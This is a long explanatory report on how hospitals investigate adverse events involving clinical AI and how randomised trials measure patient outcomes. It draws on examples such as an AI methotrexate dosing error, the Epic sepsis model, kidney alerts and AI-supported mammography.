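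The FDA has received at least 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors from Medtronic failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 episodes, that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that no patient had been harmed. It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. The company may be right, but outsiders can't check its account without the recordings.

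ECRI plans to work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform once hospitals are using them, and is looking for American hospitals to help develop a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urges hospitals that buy these devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

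## How an adverse event involving AI is investigated

After a patient is seriously injured, the hospital usually has to find out what went wrong. A common method is root cause analysis, in which a small team reconstructs the event and recommends changes. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) is an American guide to the method. "RCA2" stands for "root cause analysis and action", because the foundation thinks an analysis that leads to no action is a waste of time. The foundation also objects to the phrase "root cause", since most events have several causes.

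### Root cause analysis step by step

Suppose a hospital learns that a man has had a stroke after an AI-drafted discharge letter omitted his blood thinner. Staff first care for him, protect other patients from the same danger and set aside any equipment involved. Within 72 hours, one person scores the event for severity and likelihood, and the score determines whether it gets a full review. Many hospitals instead review only events that harmed someone. The foundation prefers to score risk because near misses happen 10 to 300 times as often as similar events that cause injury.

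The hospital then appoints a team of four to six people, including someone who knows how the ward writes its letters and someone who doesn't. The doctor who signed the letter can't join, because people involved in an event may feel guilty and demand excessive fixes, or may steer the team away from their own part in it. The team interviews the doctor instead, along with the patient or his family.

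The team draws up a timeline, visits the ward, reads the records and compares what happened with what should have happened. It then lists the contributing factors, with evidence for each. "Human error" doesn't count as a factor, so the team has to find out what made the blood thinner easy to miss. The investigation should take no more than 30 to 45 days.

Each recommended action needs a deadline, a way to measure whether it worked, and one named person (not a committee) responsible for it. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from a society of hospital risk managers, recommends holding a follow-up meeting within 60 days and checking for 12 to 18 months that staff are keeping to the plan.

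### Morbidity and mortality conferences, and postmortems

The morbidity and mortality conference (M&M) is a meeting at which clinicians discuss cases that went badly. According to *Development of clinical risk management in German hospitals*, these include complications, unusual courses of treatment and unexpected deaths. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* describes a Canadian model in which organisers choose cases by set criteria and a facilitator leads staff from several professions through a structured analysis. Afterwards, the lessons are circulated, and unresolved problems go to a quality committee. The review found no single design that had good evidence.

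Morbidity and mortality conferences vary considerably. Werthman and Steen (2025), in *Design of a Nursing Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, report that most American burn centres give nurses little or no part in them, even when the case involves a nursing error. A conference on a case involving AI would have a similar problem if nobody present knew how the software worked.

Software engineers write postmortems after outages and other triggers they have agreed on in advance. A Google engineer's slides for the meetup SRE MUC (2023) add that the team should also write one after a near miss, when only luck kept an event below the threshold. Engineers measure damage differently from hospitals in these postmortems. In a sample that Medrano Llama (2022) presents, a search service for Shakespeare's works fails for 66 minutes, and the "impact" entry lists 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue.

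| | Root cause analysis | M&M conference | Software postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Serious harm, or a high risk score | A complication, an unusual course of treatment or an unexpected death | An outage, data loss or another agreed trigger |
| Who takes part | Four to six people who were not involved | Doctors, sometimes with nurses and other professions | Engineers, usually including those who dealt with the fault |
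| Main evidence | Interviews, records, equipment and a site visit | The patient's records and the clinicians' account | Logs, metrics and a timeline |
| What must come out | Contributing factors, and actions with owners and measures | Lessons for colleagues and, ideally, problems for a quality committee | A written account of the causes, and a list of fixes |

To investigate an adverse event involving AI, investigators need the patient's records to document the injury and the software logs to show the model's output. Often only an interview can establish why the doctor accepted that output.

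### Why investigations so often end in retraining

The National Patient Safety Foundation ranks fixes by how little they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The strongest include "forcing functions", which make the mistake impossible, such as tubing that fits only the correct connector. Software alerts, checklists and lighter workloads are intermediate. Training, new policies, warnings and double checks are weaker, and the foundation says every review should produce at least one intermediate or stronger action.

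For the discharge letter, telling doctors to read drafts more carefully would be a weaker action. An alert when a draft omits a drug on the patient's chart would be intermediate. Blocking the signature until the doctor had marked every drug on the chart as continued or stopped would be a stronger action.

A doctor's review of an AI draft is a double check, in which one party reviews another's work. The foundation ranks this below having two nurses calculate a dose independently. Many drafting tools therefore rely mainly on a type of safeguard that safety specialists consider weak.

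Most investigations recommend few strong actions. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, analysed 300 Australian investigations of incidents at the highest level of harm, 39 percent of which used root cause analysis. Some of the 1,006 recommendations combined several kinds of action, so the team made 1,314 classifications, of which 6 percent were strong, 51 percent medium and 43 percent weak. Training and education made up 16 percent of the classifications.

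These figures may overstate how strong the recommendations were, because Bowditch and colleagues counted 250 reviews or improvements of existing policies as medium, whereas the National Patient Safety Foundation lists policy changes among the weaker actions. Counting them as weak would raise the weak share to about 62 percent. The pattern isn't limited to Australia. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of earlier studies, judged less than 7 percent of recommendations to be strong or focused on the system.

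Investigators tend to recommend changing people because they often find fault with people. In the Australian reports, 47 percent of the contributing factors concerned individuals or teams, and 32 investigations found only factors of this kind. Almost a quarter of the investigations found no contributing factors. Bowditch and colleagues point out that investigators often rely entirely on interviews and documents, which make individuals' actions easy to see. They recommend that investigators also run simulations and watch how staff actually work.

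"Strong" and "weak" are predictions of how well a recommendation will work, and the Australian study did not measure whether the recommendations prevented injuries. Bowditch and colleagues also found little evidence that healthcare investigations of any kind reduce harm. This is a poor basis for investigating AI, which requires technical evidence that many investigators have never had to collect.

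### A conference for AI failures

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the morbidity and mortality (M&M) conference for errors and near misses involving clinical AI. It has five steps: somebody detects the event, a clinician fills in a short form, staff preserve the evidence, a group from several disciplines reviews the case, and somebody tracks the resulting actions.

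The form has 12 fields. The clinician gives the case a title and notes how it was discovered, where it happened, which tool was involved, who was using it and for what kind of patient. The next four fields cover the model's input, its output, what a safe output would have been and what was wrong with the actual one. The last two cover the harm and published evidence that the output was unsafe.

The form uses one field for harm that occurred and harm that could plausibly have occurred. NHS England tells hospitals to record these in separate fields, which seems wiser because a serious near miss and a death can otherwise look alike in a summary. The form also lacks a field for what the clinician did with the output, although Mui and colleagues elsewhere list this among the minimum facts to collect.

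Evidence is harder to preserve for an AI system than for ordinary equipment. A hospital can lock a faulty infusion pump in a cupboard, but it can't do that with a model on a vendor's servers. Staff need to save the prompt, the output, the model version and any logs before the vendor updates the model or deletes the records. It also helps to save what the doctor saw on the screen, since a doctor may never see a warning that takes three clicks to reach.

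Investigators then use ten more fields to try to reconstruct the event. They record who owns the tool, what the hospital approved it for, how the clinician used it, and whether it was fully approved, on trial, or an unapproved consumer chatbot. They also look for the exact version and settings, any gaps in the source data, and the reason existing monitoring missed the problem. Mui and colleagues don't want missing technical details to stop a review. If the logs are gone, the review group records that as a limit on its findings and, where relevant, as a weakness the hospital has to fix.

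### The methotrexate refill

In one of their five example cases, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks her new family doctor for a refill of methotrexate, which patients take once a week for this disease. Her old records list 10 mg tablets but not the frequency, and her bottle's label gives the dose as 10 mg daily. A patient who followed that label would take 70 mg a week instead of 10, which could damage her liver and bone marrow or kill her.

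The researchers gave these details to Claude Opus 4.7, which has since been superseded. It recommended refilling the drug at 10 mg daily, with routine blood tests in six weeks. A safe answer would have warned that daily dosing was a dangerous error and told the doctor to verify the prescription before refilling it.

Mui and colleagues classify each case in four parts, including the trigger, the mechanism and the clinical pathway. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, here an incomplete drug history combined with a wrong label. The mechanism is how the AI produced the risk, here by relying on the label and missing a well-known hazard. The clinical pathway is the effect on care, here an inappropriate recommendation that could cause severe harm if the doctor accepted it.

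The fourth part is corrective action. Proposals include an automatic check on how often a patient takes methotrexate, a step to verify the drug history, a warning when outside records are incomplete, pharmacist review of high-risk refills, and monitoring of similar cases. The automatic check looks most promising because it follows a fixed rule and doesn't depend on a person or a language model noticing the problem. On the National Patient Safety Foundation's scale, it would rate as "intermediate" if it only raised an alert, and probably as "stronger" if it blocked the prescription.

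It helps to separate the trigger, incomplete records from other clinics, from the mechanism, the model's failure to name the missing information that affected its advice. If the review stopped at the trigger, the hospital might only ask other clinics for better records. The model's instructions already required it to name such gaps. Rewording them might help a little, but a fixed rule is safer.

The framework was tested on only five cases. The two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but both had helped write the proposal. The cases came from prompts that the researchers gave to models, so they involved no patients, busy clinics or missing logs. When other researchers studied the grading of drug errors, agreement was far lower for real hospital patients than for written scenarios, and the same could easily happen with this framework. Nobody has yet tested prospectively whether hospitals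 can use it or whether it prevents harm.

### From a weakness to an injury

The methotrexate case stops at the recommendation. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, set out a five-stage pathway for following an event all the way to the patient. In the methotrexate case, it might run like this:

1. Upstream vulnerability: the old records don't give the frequency.
2. AI behaviour: the model recommends a daily dose.
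3. Human and workflow response: the doctor accepts the recommendation without checking it.
4. Decision or effect on the system: the pharmacy dispenses methotrexate for daily use.
5. Harm: the woman's bone marrow fails and she develops a serious infection.

Someone can prevent the harm at any step before the last. The doctor might know the drug well enough to reject the recommendation, or the pharmacist might phone to question the prescription. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore warn against treating every model error as an injury. An investigator who finds the dangerous recommendation still has to find out whether the woman took the tablets.

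They also warn that a technically correct output can hurt people. In a hypothetical example, a model correctly identifies 300 patients a month who need a specialist, but the clinic can see only 200. After six months, 600 people are in the queue, and a new patient waits three months. If a patient's cancer spreads during that wait, a review of the model's output will find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in a referral threshold that nobody matched to the clinic's capacity.

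Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that real events don't always follow the five stages in order. They chose their literature to illustrate the argument rather than searching systematically, and nobody has validated their scheme prospectively. It is mainly useful as a reminder to examine the stages between the model and the patient. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want incident reports to cover those stages too, including how the user responded, what happened next and, where possible, how many times people had used the tool.

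### Whose error was it?

If the doctor had signed the methotrexate refill, Mui and colleagues would ask where the risk entered and why nobody stopped it, rather than choose between blaming the doctor and blaming the software. They call this "tool-in-loop attribution" and say it avoids blame but keeps accountability, because somebody still has to make each change.

Experiments on automation bias show why investigators can't conclude much from a doctor's signature. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0 percent accurate. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but a systematically biased one cut it by 11.3.

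Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions, which regulators had hoped would help users catch mistakes. With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was 2.3 points less than without them. That difference could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have helped a little or not at all.

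Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

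More recent studies have found similar effects with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably larger. Because these doctors had already been trained in AI, a hospital that responds to an AI error with more training should not expect that to solve the problem.

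Citations can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. After seeing the advice, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

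Doctors were more likely to abandon an initially correct answer when the model's wrong answer seemed well supported. They did so in 15 of 23 cases where they thought the model's citations supported its answer, but in only 2 of 25 where they thought no citation did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves rated whether the citations supported the answer, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, an investigator should save the citations along with the answer.

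Doctors also miss errors when they review drafts, a different task from diagnosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors checked 18 AI-drafted messages to patients, four of them flawed. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four, yet 90 percent called the drafts trustworthy.

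For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error. Under just culture, that would count against disciplining any one of them. An investigator could run the same kind of test by giving other doctors the draft that caused the harm, with the same amount of time to read it and no hint that anything is wrong.

Some evidence points away from over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors apparently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but this doesn't show what they would do with a bad one. *For the record* reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But review takes time. Clinicians in one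 simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so if a hospital allows only two, the schedule is a contributing factor when an error is missed.

### What the logs are for

When the man with the missing blood thinner has his stroke, there are at least three possible explanations, all consistent with the same signed letter. The hospital's software may have sent the model an old medication list that lacked the drug. The model may have received the right list and left the drug out. Or the model's draft may have included the drug, and the doctor accidentally deleted the line while editing.

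The first explanation calls for a repair to the data feed, the second for a better model or an automatic check, and the third perhaps for a change to the editing screen. With a log of the full input, the full draft and the doctor's edits, an investigator could tell the three explanations apart in minutes. The doctor may not remember what happened, having signed dozens of letters since.

The team needs a brain scan, an examination and the man's own account of what he can no longer do, because it can't establish from the log that he had a stroke or how badly it disabled him. The team also needs to know whether he had stopped taking the drug, since he might have had tablets left at home.

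Hospitals often don't control this evidence. Mui and colleagues warn that prompts, hidden instructions, versions and logs may all be unavailable when a vendor runs the tool or updates it often. Updates are common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9 percent of radiology AI devices had received a new software version. If the vendor has replaced the model and kept no record of the old one, running the same notes through the new version may produce a letter without the error.

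Suppose the vendor deletes drafts after 30 days to protect patients' privacy. By the time the man has his stroke in week seven, the draft is gone. The hospital can still establish that the letter omitted the drug and that he was harmed, but it can't tell which of the three explanations is right or search other drafts for the same fault. The investigators have only a signature and an interview, and will probably recommend that doctors read more carefully. A better recommendation would be to change the contract so that the vendor keeps the inputs, drafts and version numbers for at least a year and gives investigators access to them.

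## Why clinical trials measure patient outcomes and not accuracy alone

An investigation can show why one man had a stroke after a hospital letter left out his blood thinner, but not whether AI-drafted letters lead to more strokes than letters doctors write themselves. The best way to find that out is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the new treatment and researchers record what happens to everyone.

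### How a trial works

Suppose a hospital wants to test its AI tool for drafting letters. A computer randomly assigns each patient to an AI-drafted letter or an ordinary one, and the patients with ordinary letters form the control group. If doctors chose which patients got AI-drafted letters, they might use the tool mainly for simple cases, and those patients would do better regardless of the letters. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck is probably due to the tool.

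Before the trial starts, the researchers register a primary endpoint, the one result they will use to judge the tool. It might be death or an unplanned return to hospital within 90 days. This makes it harder to measure 20 things and report only the best result. With 20 unrelated measures and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, a tool that did nothing would have a 64 percent chance of appearing to change at least one.

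Doctors who see the tool's drafts may pick up habits that carry over to the control group's letters. Researchers can limit this with a cluster design, which randomises whole wards or clinics instead of individual patients.

Large trials usually have an independent safety board, which looks at the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. The rules often make it easier to stop for harm than for benefit. In a trial of kidney alerts, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, set the limit at a P value of 0.005 for harm and 0.001 for benefit. (A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the alerts had no effect.)

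Software companies also run randomised experiments, called A/B tests, in which some users get version A of a product and others get version B. The method is the same as in a clinical trial, but most of the rules are different.

| | Typical A/B test | Typical clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The company rarely asks users | Patients agree in writing, unless an ethics committee waives this |
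| Endpoint | Clicks, sales, speed or errors | Ideally death, disability, admission or symptoms |
| Follow-up | Days or weeks | Weeks to years, often after the patient has gone home |
| Stopping | The company decides | Researchers set rules in advance, and an independent board applies them |

A hospital could run an A/B test on its drafting tool and learn within a week which version doctors edit less, but counting strokes would take months.

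### CAST and the trouble with surrogates

Because outcomes take so long to observe, researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement they expect to predict the outcome. Some surrogates are reliable. For example, lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so a drop in blood pressure is already some evidence that a new drug will prevent them. Other surrogates have badly misled doctors, and the standard example comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

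People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. CAST randomised patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. It enrolled only people whose extra beats the drugs had been able to suppress, so by that surrogate measure the treatment had already worked in all of them.

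NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is one extra death for about every 21 people treated. Two-thirds of the deaths came from arrhythmias, which the drugs were meant to prevent. The organisers had stopped both drugs early because of the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against giving either drug to such patients, even though it may suppress the extra beats at first.

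A doctor treating 20 of these patients would have seen about one extra death in ten months. The patients had recently had heart attacks, so no one would have thought to report it, and a recording of the patient's heartbeat would have shown the drug working as intended. Only a comparison of hundreds of patients could reveal the harm.

Accuracy is a surrogate for patient outcomes. An accurate model should help patients if doctors notice its output, act on it and have a treatment that works, but a study of accuracy tests none of those conditions.

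### The Epic sepsis model

Some models are less accurate than their makers reported. Epic, a medical records company, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the first version.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then carried out an external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or times not used to build it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.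 (MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63 percent of the time, which is a different thing.)

Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies and found a pooled value of 0.65.

To judge how seriously to take an alert, a nurse needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, which an AUC doesn't provide. It depends on sensitivity, prevalence and specificity. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, quote earlier research that put sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, at 33 percent at the standard alert setting. Prevalence here is 7 percent. The published figures imply that specificity, the share of patients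 without sepsis whom the model doesn't flag, was about 82 percent.

In 1,000 hospital stays, then, 70 patients have sepsis. The model flags 23 of them and misses 47. It also flags 18 percent of the other 930, which is 167 false alarms. Of the 190 alerts, 23 are correct:

(0.33 × 0.07) ÷ (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.18 × 0.93) = 12 percent

On a ward where only 2 percent of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value below 4 percent. A hospital therefore can't rely on the predictive value measured at another hospital where sepsis is more common. MedCity News also reported that the model found few cases that clinicians had missed.

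The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a Michigan researcher who says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, a definition the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little use to patients. The tool's first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so a model can score well by predicting infections the doctor already suspects.

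Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures this time, and it performed better than the first version at every site. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

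False alarms are still common. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of alerts were correct (the positive predictive value). In Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of them, along with 163 of the other 959, so 13 percent of its alerts were correct. The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold might miss most of its cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

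The 60 percent figure also overstates the model's performance. Epic's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases in Michigan. With them included, the model caught about 42 percent of cases.

The alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

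This study wasn't designed to measure deaths, but a trial of the model's first version did measure patient outcomes. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised about 600 emergency patients whom the model had flagged. For half of them, the system showed the warning to doctors and notified a pharmacist. Those patients got antibiotics sooner, after a median of 2.3 hours rather than 3.0, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and took place in one hospital, and the pharmacist's involvement may explain much of the benefit, but a mediocre model can evidently help patients if somebody acts on its warnings.

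### Kidney alerts that were correct

Doctors often overlook acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, although a blood test for creatinine reveals it. Many hospitals therefore added a pop-up alert to their record systems. The alert that Wilson and colleagues tested follows a fixed rule and uses no machine learning, so it isn't clinical AI as defined here. Their trial is still a useful test of whether correct information is enough to improve patient outcomes, because the alert was almost never wrong. Of the 6,030 patients in the trial, only 11 turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors.

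The trial ran in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The record system randomised each patient automatically. For about half of them, it showed the alert to every clinician who opened the chart and was authorised to order treatment. For the rest, it logged the alert without showing it to anyone.

The alerts improved process measures. Doctors ordered an intravenous drip for 38.4 percent of patients in the alert group and 34.8 percent of controls, and they recorded the diagnosis for 70.0 percent and 63.0 percent. The primary endpoint (worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days) occurred in 21.3 percent of the alert group and 20.9 percent of controls. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 7 percent reduction in risk to a 13 percent increase.

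In the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6 percent of the alert group died (59 patients), compared with 8.6 percent of controls (33 patients). Wilson and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this difference was due to chance. The P value was 0.003, and differences in the patients' age and illness explained only part of the gap. The death rate among controls wasn't unusually low, since the rate in the same hospitals two years earlier was also 8.6 percent. The team had also added a test for differences between hospitals to its protocol before alerts began at either of the two.

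The finding also calls for caution because the team divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and if researchers divide patients in enough ways, one group will usually look alarming. Extra fluids, other drugs and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. Across all six hospitals, 8.9 percent of patients died both with and without alerts, because the death rate in the teaching hospitals was slightly lower with alerts. If the harm is taken at face value, that benefit might be real too. Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating", but their statement that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect" goes further than the evidence. The deaths justify another trial in non-teaching hospitals, but they don't establish that the alerts killed anyone.

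Ethics committees had waived consent because a pop-up seemed harmless. The safety board could not spot the pattern because its analyses weren't broken down by hospital. Wilson says in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) that most institutions "wouldn't systematically test these things".

Later trials gave doctors more than just a warning. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts that named drugs that might be damaging the kidneys. Among 5,060 patients, doctors stopped such a drug within a day for 61.1 percent of the alert group and 55.9 percent of controls. Poor outcomes were slightly less common with the alerts (23.1 percent versus 25.3 percent), but chance could explain the difference. Patients taking acid-reducing drugs did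 seem to benefit, but stopping those drugs accounted for only about a tenth of the effect, which is a reason to treat that result with caution too.

In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Aklilu, Menez and colleagues had a physician and a pharmacist write advice for each patient. Doctors who received the recommendations carried out 33.8 percent of them. Doctors in the control group took 24.3 percent of the same kinds of steps without being advised to. Patients did no better with the advice, as 19.8 percent had poor outcomes, compared with 18.4 percent without it.

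Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, used a model to find patients at risk before their kidneys failed, and sent a kidney specialist to half of them. The visits didn't measurably reduce kidney injury, which developed in 42 percent of patients who got a visit and 36 percent of the others, a difference well within chance. With only 180 patients, the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths. According to Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026), doctors fully followed 41 percent of the specialists' recommendations about drugs and fluids, compared with 68 percent in usual care, perhaps because advice about an injury that hasn't happened yet seems less urgent.

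Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies of kidney alerts and found no clear effect on deaths. Kidney injury was a little less likely to get worse, but more patients had dialysis. Results seem to depend on the type of study. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, but three randomised trials were less favourable and raised the possibility of harm. A hospital that compares its results before and after it installs an alert may credit the alert with improvements that would have happened anyway.

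Other warnings have saved lives. Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 15,965 patients in Taiwan to test a model that reads electrocardiograms and warns doctors about hospital patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients died in the alert group and 4.3 percent in the control group. The confidence interval barely excludes no effect. Most of the benefit was in patients the model had rated as high-risk, who also received more intensive care, which makes the result more believable.

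### Mammography, before and after a trial

Computer-aided detection, the older of two generations of breast-screening software, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998, and Medicare soon began paying extra for its use. Within about a decade, American radiologists were using it for most screening mammograms, although no large trial had shown that women screened with it did better.

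In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared about 500,000 American mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without it. The comparison was large but not randomised, and it provided no evidence that the software helped, although insurers had been paying for it for more than ten years.

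Sweden tested the newer kind of AI before adopting it widely. The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two and highlighted suspicious findings. Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

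Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily make women healthier, because some tumours would never have caused trouble, and a woman who has surgery for one of them is worse off. The trial's primary endpoint was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next round of screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, interval cancers should become rarer.

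*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The trial was designed to test whether AI was non-inferior, which was defined in advance as no more than 20 percent worse than two radiologists. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, below the limit of 1.20, so AI met the criterion.

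ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported this as a 12 percent reduction. That is the best single estimate, but the interval includes anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial showed that AI-supported screening does about as well with far less work, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce. It didn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity did rise, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, and the same share of healthy women got the all-clear in both groups.

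Interval cancers are still a surrogate for breast cancer deaths, which would take many more years to count. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, the trial's senior researcher, Kristina Lång, calls for studies of later screening rounds. Gommers adds that the method still needs at least one radiologist.

### How many patients a trial needs

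MASAI had to be huge because interval cancers are rare, and the same is true of most serious harm. Suppose 2.0 percent of a hospital group's patients die within 90 days of going home, and a new tool might reduce that to 1.6 percent. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and they accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive. The number of patients in each group is then:

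n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.020 × 0.980 + 0.016 × 0.984] ÷ (0.020 − 0.016)²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. The trial would need about 17,300 patients per group, or 34,600 in total. The researchers would expect about 346 deaths in one group and 277 in the other, so the result would depend on a difference of about 69 deaths.

A cluster design needs even more patients. Those at the same clinic share doctors and neighbourhoods, so their outcomes tend to be alike and each extra patient adds less information. To compensate, researchers multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ICC measures how alike their outcomes are. With 500 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.002, the multiplier is 2.0, and each group needs about 34,600 patients from about 70 clinics. In their 2023 trial, Wilson and colleagues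 randomised individual patients and enrolled more of them, because simulations had shown that this was the more efficient way to deal with habits that spread between groups.

Trials are easier when poor outcomes are common. Wilson's team expected 24.5 percent of its kidney patients to reach the primary endpoint and hoped to cut that to 19.6 percent, which took only 2,512 patients per group, even at 90 percent power. (They then added a fifth to allow for doctors learning from the alerts.)

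Errors in a tool's output are often common too. To detect a fall in the share of wrong drafts from 20 to 16 percent, the same relative improvement as in the example of deaths, researchers would need about 1,440 drafts per group and no follow-up. This helps explain why so many studies measure only accuracy.

### Nineteen trials of language models

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed clinical studies of language models from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those, or 0.4 percent of the total, were prospective randomised trials. The other studies used simulated cases (1,857) or exam-style questions (1,704). At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample size under 30.

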